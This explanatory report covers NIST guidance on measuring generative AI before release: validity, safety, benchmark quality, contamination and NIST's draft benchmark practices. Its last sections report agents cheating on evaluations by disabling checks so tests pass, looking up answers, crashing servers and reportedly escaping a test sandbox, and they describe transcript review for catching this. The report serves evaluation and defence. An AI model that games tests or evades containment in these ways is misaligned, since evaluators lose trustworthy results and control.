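# Measuring validity, reliability, safety and explainability of generative AI before deployment under NIST guidance

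## What NIST asks organisations to measure before release

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement agency, within the Department of Commerce. It maintains physical standards, supplies reference materials and publishes methods for testing instruments and software. It cannot license or ban products. Congress gave it a role in managing AI risk through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which led to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released on 26 January 2023.

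The AI RMF is voluntary. Organisations of any size and in any sector can use all or part of it, and NIST warns that its actions "do not constitute a checklist". Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, the level of risk it is ready to bear to reach its goals, within legal and sector limits. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgement, but it does list what organisations should demonstrate and document before releasing a system.

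### The four functions

The AI RMF has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records for its doctors. Under Govern, the hospital decides who is accountable for the system and which rules apply to it. Under Map, it describes what the summaries are for, who will read them and what could go wrong, and it records its risk tolerance. Under Measure, it tests the system against the risks it has mapped. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead and deals with the remaining risks, which includes having a way to switch the system off. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map, and it wants the process to be iterative, because a test may reveal a risk that nobody had mapped.

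NIST divides each function into categories and then into numbered outcomes, 22 of them under Measure. Each outcome is a statement that should be true once the work is done. MEASURE 2.1, for instance, is about test sets and metrics. NIST calls this work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

### How a generative model differs from a classifier

Much of the AI RMF's vocabulary fits a classifier, a system that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. To test a spam filter, for example, an engineer collects messages whose correct labels are known and counts the filter's mistakes.

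Eighteen months later, NIST added generative models to the guidance with *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). These models "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce new content such as text, images or audio. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

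That mechanism causes several problems for the spam-filter test. The output is open-ended, so one patient's record has thousands of acceptable summaries, too many for an answer key to list. The draw is usually random, so the same record can yield a good summary one time and a bad one the next. People also use a single model for many tasks, from writing code to search and chat, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

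Many products are built on a few foundation models, which are large, general-purpose and hard to train. The hospital has probably bought access to one whose developer never considered its wards. When a summary goes wrong, NIST notes, it may be difficult to trace the fault through the supply chain to any one of the many components and data sources involved.

NIST uses the term confabulation for confidently stated false content from a generative model, commonly known as hallucination. It attributes this typical failure directly to how the models work. They continue text according to the statistics of their training data, which often produces a true sentence and sometimes a false one, and the two can read equally well. NIST gives the example of a confabulated summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

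### Choosing the metrics and the assessors

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation selects metrics for the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant. It also records the risks and characteristics that it will not or cannot measure. Without this record, a reader of the test report could mistake an untested risk for one that was tested and caused no trouble. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low.

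NIST gives suggestions for each outcome in an online companion, the Playbook. In the chapter on the *Measure* function, it proposes that organisations justify every decision not to measure something and list the metrics they considered but did not use. Listing unused metrics makes it harder for a team to try five and report only the one that came out best, though NIST does not spell out this benefit.

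Under MEASURE 1.2, organisations regularly check whether their metrics still suit the system and whether their existing safeguards work, drawing on reports of errors and of effects on the people concerned. The Playbook also suggests that they assess the external validity of all their measurements, which is the degree to which a result holds outside the test.

In MEASURE 1.3, NIST asks for assessments by "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore use only its own staff, provided that the testers did not build the system. The Playbook also suggests examining whether the testers have enough independence and resources, and whether their incentives favour finding problems. Domain experts, users and affected communities are consulted "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides how much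 to involve them.

### Valid and reliable

Two of the outcomes concern how the tests are run. Under MEASURE 2.1, the organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools so that someone else could repeat the work. Under MEASURE 2.3, it demonstrates performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. The hospital would test on records like its own, with their abbreviations and gaps, and with doctors who are short of time. Test conditions can rarely match deployment exactly, so organisations following the Playbook document the differences.

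NIST's central demand, MEASURE 2.5, is that the developer or deployer demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far that finding extends beyond the conditions in which the technology was developed. NIST takes its definitions from international standards. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a stated period under stated conditions.

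Both definitions tie the property to a particular use, so no model is valid in general. The hospital may validate its system for summarising discharge notes and still not know whether the system's advice on doses is valid, even though the same model would answer both requests.

Accuracy and robustness also contribute to an AI system's validity and trustworthiness. Accuracy is the "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", or to values accepted as true. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unanticipated uses. NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

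NIST also applies the word "valid" to tests. The Playbook's advice on MEASURE 2.5 introduces construct validity, which a test has if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. NIST gives honesty as an example of a concept that nobody can observe directly, so a team has to build an indicator for it. The evidence that a system is fit for its use comes from tests, so a high score does not validate the system if the indicator tracks something else.

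### Safe

By the definition NIST adopts, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. In MEASURE 2.6, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system about to be deployed is safe, that its residual risk (what remains after safeguards) stays within the risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely, especially when it has to operate beyond the limits of its knowledge.

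An organisation can check residual risk against its tolerance only after setting that tolerance, which it does under an earlier outcome, MAP 1.5. Risk here combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, so a rare but severe event and a frequent but minor one may both exceed the tolerance. The system should also fail safely when it receives input it can't handle well. For example, if the hospital's system is given a record in a language it handles badly, it should decline or pass the case to a person rather than write a fluent guess. The Playbook suggests stress-testing the system beyond its known limits, testing it under conditions that resemble past incidents, and documenting the range of conditions in which it has failed safely.

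For generative models, safety covers more than the definition suggests. The Profile's suggested safety actions include checking that systems properly handle requests that could lead to manipulation, extortion, cyber-attacks or the creation of weapons. A model that answers such a request well is hazardous because it is competent, and it has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense, so a count of its errors would miss the hazard.

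### Explainable and interpretable

MEASURE 2.9 calls for the organisation to explain, validate and document the model and to interpret its output in context. NIST distinguishes explainability from interpretability, though many people use the terms interchangeably. Explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", or how the system reached a result. Interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means, given the system's purpose. For a doctor reading a summary of a patient's record, explainability means being able to see which lines of the record led to a statement, while interpretability means being able to tell whether "no known allergies" means that someone asked the patient or only that the record doesn't mention any. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks call their field interpretability, although most of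 their work is explainability in NIST's terms.

The Playbook's advice on this outcome is dated. NIST recommends models that are explainable by design where they are available, such as decision trees and generalised linear models, but these cannot replace a large language model. Generative AI can only be explained after the fact, and NIST warns that such explanations may not accurately summarise a complex system. It therefore wants organisations to test the explanations for properties such as fidelity and consistency.

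### Why validity and reliability come first

NIST names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows them as the base for most of the other characteristics.

The framework gives little argument for this claim, but the reasoning is easy to supply. If the hospital's system omits drug allergies, it is unsafe however it handles malicious requests. If it behaves differently each time, an explanation of Monday's summary may not hold for Tuesday's. MEASURE 2.6 includes the same dependence by calling for safety metrics that reflect reliability and robustness.

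Validity and reliability are necessary for a trustworthy system but not sufficient. NIST describes "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" as undesirable, and it warns that improving one characteristic can weaken another. Measurement can reveal such a trade-off, but in NIST's view how to resolve it depends on the values at stake in the particular setting.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

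An AI RMF profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) keeps the framework's outcomes unchanged and adds 12 risks and a set of suggested actions. The risks are confabulation; easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; weaknesses in information security; data privacy; environmental impact; harmful bias; intellectual property; information integrity (the blurring of fact and fiction at scale); people over-relying on AI systems or becoming attached to them; and opaque components from third parties.

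Every action has a code. In MS-2.5-001, "MS" stands for Measure, "2.5" for the outcome and "001" for the first action under it; GV, MP and MG mark the other functions. This particular action is a warning against extrapolating a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". Coverage varies a good deal between the outcomes:

| Outcome | Actions in the Profile | An example |
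|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 1.1, choice of metrics | 9 | MS-1.1-009: track risks that cannot be measured quantitatively, and explain why |
| MEASURE 1.2, review of metrics | 0 | |
| MEASURE 1.3, independent assessors | 3 | MS-1.3-003: verify that those who run feedback exercises are not developing the same model |
| MEASURE 2.1, documentation of tests | 0 | |
| MEASURE 2.3, conditions like deployment | 4 | MS-2.3-003: share test results with those who can approve the release |
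| MEASURE 2.5, valid and reliable | 6 | MS-2.5-003: verify the sources and citations in the output |
| MEASURE 2.6, safe | 7 | MS-2.6-007: evaluate regularly whether people can circumvent the safety measures |
| MEASURE 2.9, explained | 2 | MS-2.9-001: apply and document explanation methods, such as counterfactual prompts |

An outcome with a blank row still applies, because the AI RMF and the Playbook do. The gaps reflect NIST's use of a public working group that concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where digital material came from). That focus is also why several actions under MEASURE 1.1 are about provenance. None of the 31 actions in the table specifies a sample size, score or threshold.

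NIST calls the science of AI measurement and safety generally immature and says current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to real use. It notes, for example, that passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model is valid or reliable in that profession. The Profile covers only risks for which evidence existed in July 2024 and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Its finding that language models gave minimal help with biological threats beyond what a search engine offers applies to the models of that time.

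### Quantitative and qualitative measurement

MEASURE 2.3 allows an organisation to measure performance "qualitatively or quantitatively". Quantitative measurement produces a number, while qualitative measurement produces a description or a judgement, often about what people understood or did.

Error rates are the standard quantitative example, and the Playbook names two, the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Suppose the hospital tests its system on 1,000 records, of which 200 mention a drug allergy. If the summaries omit the allergy in 10 of those 200 cases, the false negative rate is 5%. If they add an allergy in 8 of the other 800, the false positive rate is 1%. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 98.2% would hide this difference, and the omissions are probably more dangerous here. Both rates require ground truth, an answer the testers know to be right. Testers can check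 an allergy against the record, but they have no ground truth for whether a summary is good.

One qualitative example is the Playbook's suggestion that organisations test explanations before deployment with the people who will use them, to learn whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. The hospital could show a dozen doctors summaries with links to the source passages and ask what they conclude from each. Several might take the absence of an allergy line to mean that the patient has no allergies. An error rate would not reveal this misreading, because those summaries contain no error.

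Twelve doctors are too few to show how common the misreading is, but the hospital can use this qualitative finding to choose what to measure. It can then count such misreadings in a larger trial and set a limit on them.

### Where the guidance stands in December 2026

NIST is revising AI RMF 1.0, as its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page has stated since at least June 2026, and will update the Playbook once the framework is finished. A statement at the top of the online *Executive Summary* explains that part of the task is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed. MEASURE 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.9 mention none of these subjects, although the revision may go beyond what the plan called for. NIST had published no revised version by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text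 is still current.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications. The new term implies nothing about how capable a system is. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, leaves the statutes unchanged and does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents. The AI RMF and the Profile can therefore keep their names. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its long-standing topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". The *Cyber SI Profile* page from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, applies the new name even to working sessions held in spring 2026, months before the order.

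NIST also now numbers new documents in a Special Publication (SP) 2400 series. One of them, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. It is numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, while earlier editions were numbered NIST AI 100-2. NIST released it as a draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

NIST's centre for testing advanced AI has had three names, and its test reports appear under whichever name it had at the time. NIST established it under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, to build up the science of safe AI. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.

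Most of NIST's newer guidance on measurement is still in draft. The recent work includes NIST AI 800-2 on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-3 on the statistics of test scores, the TEVV-Athlon draft on combining different kinds of test, and a pilot evaluation called ARIA. In July 2026 the agency added an AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

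## Validity: whether a test measures what it claims

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that gives legal advice to tenants, and offers the chatbot's high score on a US bar exam as evidence that it is ready for release. Under MEASURE 2.5, the company has to demonstrate that the chatbot is valid for its intended use. In its Playbook, NIST suggests documenting how the organisation measures construct, internal and external validity. The exam score is questionable evidence of all three.

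### Construct, internal and external validity

The exam's construct validity is doubtful, because it may not measure what the company wants to know, which is how well the chatbot advises tenants. It measures how often the chatbot answers exam questions correctly. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's testing centre, describes the same mismatch in mathematics, where evaluators claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy on mathematics problems.

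The mismatch does less harm with human candidates, because a graduate who passes the exam can usually also read a lease, ask about missing facts and notice when a question is too hard. A language model may pass without having these abilities. Exam questions supply every fact needed for the answer, so the score doesn't measure whether the chatbot would ask for missing ones. If a tenant writes only that the landlord won't fix the heating, a good adviser would begin by asking what the lease says and how long the heating has been off.

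A test has internal validity if nothing other than the factor under study explains the result. The company attributes its score to legal knowledge, but the chatbot may have seen the questions during training, or the testers may have reworded their instructions until the score rose. A strict answer format could also lower the score if the scoring program rejects correct answers because of their form. The company can check each of these explanations separately. For example, it could change the names, sums of money and order of the options in each question while keeping the law the same. If the score drops, part of the original score depended on those details.

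The score's external validity is limited too. Even a perfect measure of skill at exam questions would cover only the law on the exam, in the exam's English. Tenants, however, ask about local rent rules, upload photographs of letters and misread the answers they get. Under MEASURE 2.5, the company documents such limits. The Playbook also suggests logging every attempt to use a system outside its valid range, and either warning the user or passing the case to a person. The tenants' chatbot might do this when asked about immigration law. Field tests with real tenants would give more direct evidence than any exam.

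### What a narrow test can support

The Generative AI Profile's first action under this outcome, MS-2.5-001, is the warning against extrapolating from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests. The bar exam is a narrow test because it samples one kind of task. Testing is unsystematic when staff type in whatever questions come to mind, because nobody knows which tenants' problems those questions represent. Evidence is anecdotal when it consists of a few memorable cases, such as a demonstration that impressed the board.

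All three mistakes are easy to make with generative models because people are used to judging each other this way. Someone who can fluently explain a difficult point of contract law can probably also add up the rent arrears, but a language model's abilities are less even.

The warning also applies to evidence of failure. One absurd answer that circulates online shows that the chatbot can fail in that way, but not how often it does. To estimate the failure rate, the company has to decide which questions the chatbot should be able to handle and then draw a sample from them. The Profile does not explain how to do either.

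### From a concept to a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a detailed proposal from researchers at Microsoft and two universities, argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face. For more than fifty years, social scientists have measured things like ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Good legal advice, mathematical reasoning and harmlessness are similar.

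Their framework, adapted from political science, has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term such as "good legal advice". Evaluators narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things they can observe. They might decide that advice is good if it states the law correctly, asks for any missing fact that would change the answer, mentions deadlines and refers serious cases to a lawyer. They use this definition to develop measurement instruments, such as test questions, instructions for graders and a rule for combining the grades. They then apply the instruments to produce the measurements.

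Wallach and colleagues use the real case of measuring how much text in a system's output demeans social groups. Their definition lists specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Annotators count how often each pattern occurs, and the sum of the counts is the measurement. A critic who thinks the result is wrong can then dispute either the list or the counting. For example, the critic could object that the list leaves out slurs, which is a flaw in the definition however carefully the annotators worked. Separating the definition from the counting also lets people who cannot read the test code debate the definition, including housing lawyers and tenants in the tenants' case.

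In machine learning, they argue, researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two popular benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own definitions. Some may have counted a factually true generalisation as a stereotype while others did not.

The framework includes seven checks of a measurement's validity. A housing lawyer could check whether the company's definition looks reasonable (face validity) and whether it omits anything important, such as the risk of eviction (content validity). Scores should agree with those from an established test of the same concept (convergent validity) and differ from those on a test of something else, such as fluent English (discriminant validity). They should also fit what people already know about the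 concept (hypothesis validity) and predict outside events, such as later complaints (predictive validity). Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. If the company's graders reward warnings, its developers may build a chatbot that gives so many warnings that its advice is hard to find.

Wallach and colleagues also reply to objections they have met in practice. Some people say that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They answer that this is no longer enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. Others say they already check their tests against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that this covers one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels may themselves be doubtful. They concede that adopting the framework would be a lot of work. However, their case rests on examples, and they report no trial showing that teams build better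 tests with the framework than without it. The framework is also less useful where the concept is hardly in dispute, such as whether a program runs.

They warn against "naïvely" transferring competency tests designed for humans, such as the bar exam, to AI systems. Anyone who adapts such a test has to make a new argument for what it measures.

### How well published benchmarks do

To find out how common these weaknesses are, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for such benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to screen out irrelevant papers. Experts read the remaining 522 and kept those that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. In all, 29 reviewers answered 21 questions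 about each benchmark's concept, tasks, scoring and claims.

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
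| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The first row makes the field look better than it is, since 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The sampling of test items was often weak too. Developers relied entirely on data already at hand for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly for another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

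These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that matter a good deal in release decisions. Even so, nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the concept, measure only that concept, sample items that represent the task, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for what it contains. They are more doubtful about treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning.

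The review covers what developers wrote about their benchmarks. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the scores. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure. Valid tests of the same concept should rank the models in a similar order and agree less with tests of different concepts. Desai and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

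Many correlations between safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing, such as refusal, bias or the ability to detect unsafe content, were near zero or negative. Among capability benchmarks, tests of "reasoning" correlated with tests of "knowledge" about as strongly as with each other, so the two labels may not stand for separate abilities.

Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual answers. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers an item correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers, using AUC, the chance that the formula ranks a correct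 answer above an incorrect one. Among benchmarks with the same label, separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability and 0.032 for safety. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for safety suggests that safety benchmarks with the same label have less in common than capability benchmarks do.

The scoring method also mattered, sometimes more than the concept. In a regression on three concepts, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly (a coefficient of 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). When Desai and colleagues divided scoring methods into only model graders and all others, the concept no longer predicted agreement. When a developer compares two safety scores, the difference may therefore come from the graders.

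BBQ is labeled a test of social bias, but the label looks wrong. Its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. In one item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues took BBQ's average correlation with reasoning tests, ignoring the sign, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias tests. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so the accuracy score tracks reasoning more closely than bias.

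Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. "Safety" may cover several largely unrelated properties, in which case good tests of it would give different results. The researchers also did not control for general ability, which may explain much of the overlap between capability tests. Still, two refusal benchmarks with equally apt names might rank the same models differently, which matters to anyone who relies on only one.

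Their method can also support a test's validity. Developers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, a fault that refusal benchmarks miss. As the designers had expected, models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal. Treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of concepts.

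### NIST's draft procedure for benchmark tests

On 30 January 2026, NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, released NIST AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on running benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. It covers benchmarks that software can run and score, and has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

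*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should first write down their objective, including the capability or other construct they want to measure and what they will use the result for (Practice 1.1). The tenants' company might write that it wants to measure how accurately the chatbot describes housing law in one state, to decide whether to start a trial with users. An objective can also concern worst-case rather than average performance, which suits high-stakes decisions.

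Next, evaluators choose benchmarks that meet the objective (Practice 1.2). They document what each one measures, and whether it measures their target directly or only by proxy. The bar exam is a proxy, so the company would have to document it as one. Evaluators also consider risks such as contamination. If no existing benchmark fits, the company has to write its own questions, and Wallach's and Bean's advice is then more useful than a guide to choosing benchmarks.

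The second part covers running the test. Evaluators first design a protocol, the set of conditions under which the model will answer (Practice 2.1). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's design principles as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. These can conflict. If the company gives every rival model the same bare prompt, the comparison is fair, but the results may not show how its product will perform with its own instructions and a search tool. The protocol also sets the number of attempts per question and whether the model has internet access. Internet access matters especially because a model that can search may find the answers. While running the test, evaluators track the results (Practice 2.3) and look for bugs in the test itself (Practice 2.4).

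In the third part, evaluators analyse the scores and state their uncertainty (Practice 3.1). They share details of the evaluation and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals (Practice 3.2). The draft describes releasing transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. Evaluators also qualify their claims (Practice 3.3). For example, the company could report the share of multiple-choice questions on one state's housing law that its chatbot answered correctly without internet access, but not that the chatbot understands housing law.

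NIST considers benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with stable answers that software can verify. They work less well when quality is subjective, the task keeps changing or a person takes part. For example, a benchmark could test whether a model correctly states the notice period a landlord must give, as long as someone updates the answers when the law changes. It would be a poor way to learn whether a frightened tenant understands the advice and acts on it.

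NIST adds that benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Benchmarks do save time and money, but these organisations are also the least able to check whether a benchmark fits their purpose.

### Objections to the draft

On 31 March 2026, the last day for public comment, 18 civil-society organisations sent NIST a joint letter. The National Fair Housing Alliance led the effort, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter. The Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the project but finds a gap at the start of the procedure.

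The Alliance had tried the draft on language models that recommend houses to buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the most important decisions come when evaluators define what to measure. If they leave discrimination out of the objective, they can follow every later step correctly and still miss the harm. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, this objection is to the definition, not the instruments.

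The signatories want evaluators in high-stakes fields to test for disparate treatment, which they define as different outputs for identical inputs across protected groups, and for disparate impact, or unequal outcomes. They want legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives, and NIST to advise on what to do when a test reveals harm or shows a system is unfit for its purpose. They also prioritize new benchmarks for housing, lending, criminal justice and similar fields, because existing ones were not designed to detect steering.

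In the housing trial described in the letter, staff who read the raw output found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance also noted that a provider may withdraw the model used as grader, which breaks the test. It therefore recommends human review, red teaming and field testing alongside benchmarks in high-stakes fields.

The signatories ask NIST to "require" several practices, which it cannot do through voluntary guidance. Their central point still holds, because a test cannot reveal a harm that nobody defined.

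The Princeton researchers pointed to a different gap and asked NIST to make reliability an objective alongside capability. NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI testing methods, already cites AI 800-2 in its July guidance on automated evaluations as one of the works that go deeper into testing systems that use tools or carry out long tasks.

### Test items in the training data

A well-chosen benchmark can lose its validity when models train on its questions. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. A model that has trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this contamination. It damages internal validity because part of the score comes from memorization. Old bar-exam questions are an obvious risk, since they circulate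 with answers and commentary.

Bean and colleagues point out that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. A model may have memorised part of an answer or a closely related problem. If the field spends years improving its results on one benchmark, it will tend to keep the techniques that suit that benchmark, which has much the same effect as training on it. Reusing old material adds to the risk, and 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review drew on human exams or other existing sources.

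Testers can detect contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions of the GSM8K type, probably because of contamination. They recommend adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that marks the test files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model reproduces it. Both uses fail if someone copies the questions without the string. Testers can also keep some items secret or generate new ones by a procedure. Fresh items solve the problem only for a while, and a procedure can generate only the kinds of question its author thought of.

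Outsiders have trouble measuring contamination directly because they usually cannot see the training data. Keller and colleagues list the degree of overlap between training and test data as an open question.

NIST launched its own testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. The programme's road map describes voluntary tests on data that developers have not seen, in a sequestered environment that NIST provides (NIST, 2026). Because NIST also supplies the metrics and scoring, different developers' results should be comparable. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three tasks so far, which cover image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, all for models that handle both images and text.

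AITE's blind data improves internal validity by preventing the most direct form of contamination, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Developers can still train on similar material once they know roughly what the tasks are. Hiding the questions also makes construct validity harder to check, because outside experts cannot examine the questions to judge whether they measure the right thing. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. AITE does not yet help the tenants' company, which needs a test of legal advice.

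### Agents that exploit flaws in a test

A model with a search tool can look up a test's answers even if it hasn't memorised them. Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models doing this with benchmark answers online. NIST's *Background* reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many benchmarks.

The problem is greatest with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and can run code or use other tools. In late 2025 CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the evaluators meant to measure and how they built the test, in a way that makes the result invalid. Under this definition, a model can cheat without intending to or breaking an explicit rule.

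They distinguish two types. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of information that gives the solution away. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. CAISI found both:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
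| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

These percentages are shares of all runs, so their effect on a score depends on how many tasks the agents solved. If an agent appeared to solve 20% of CVE-Bench tasks, for example, a 4.8% cheating rate would account for nearly a quarter of its successes. The rates are lower bounds for the models that CAISI had tested by November 2025.

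Other evidence suggests that the problem grows with capability. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which cannot be passed honestly, so an apparent success indicates cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates cannot be applied to ordinary tests, where honest success is possible, but they do show how readily a model may exploit a loophole when it cannot complete a task as intended.

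CAISI used other language models to search its transcripts for cheating. It gave each reviewer model the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI also told them the intended solution, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Staff checked the flagged cases by hand and revised the instructions where the reviewers disagreed. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute on building such tools, to which CAISI has since contributed.

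Transcript review can catch loopholes that nobody foresaw, but reviewers can miss a new trick or flag a legitimate but unusual solution. When an outside evaluator keeps the transcripts private, readers also have to trust its review. SWE-bench's transcripts were public, so after users discovered that agents were finding later versions of the code in a project's history, they could check how much this had affected the rankings.

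Evaluators can also close the loopholes by restricting internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit only a few approved websites. These limits reduce external validity somewhat, because working programmers have the internet and an agent without it may perform below its real level. The limits also work only if agents can't get around them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports, from before AITE's launch, that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face.

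Clearer rules are another remedy. CAISI had never told agents that they must use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench, so crashing the server broke no stated rule. It added that requirement and relaxed a ban on looking up additional information, since human researchers would normally read the target's source code. Evaluators must also enforce the rules, or a model that ignores them scores higher than one that complies. CAISI suggests discarding the offending runs where violations are rare and scoring those runs as failures where violations are common. Either way, the score depends on how well the reviewers identify violations.

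### Models that recognise a test

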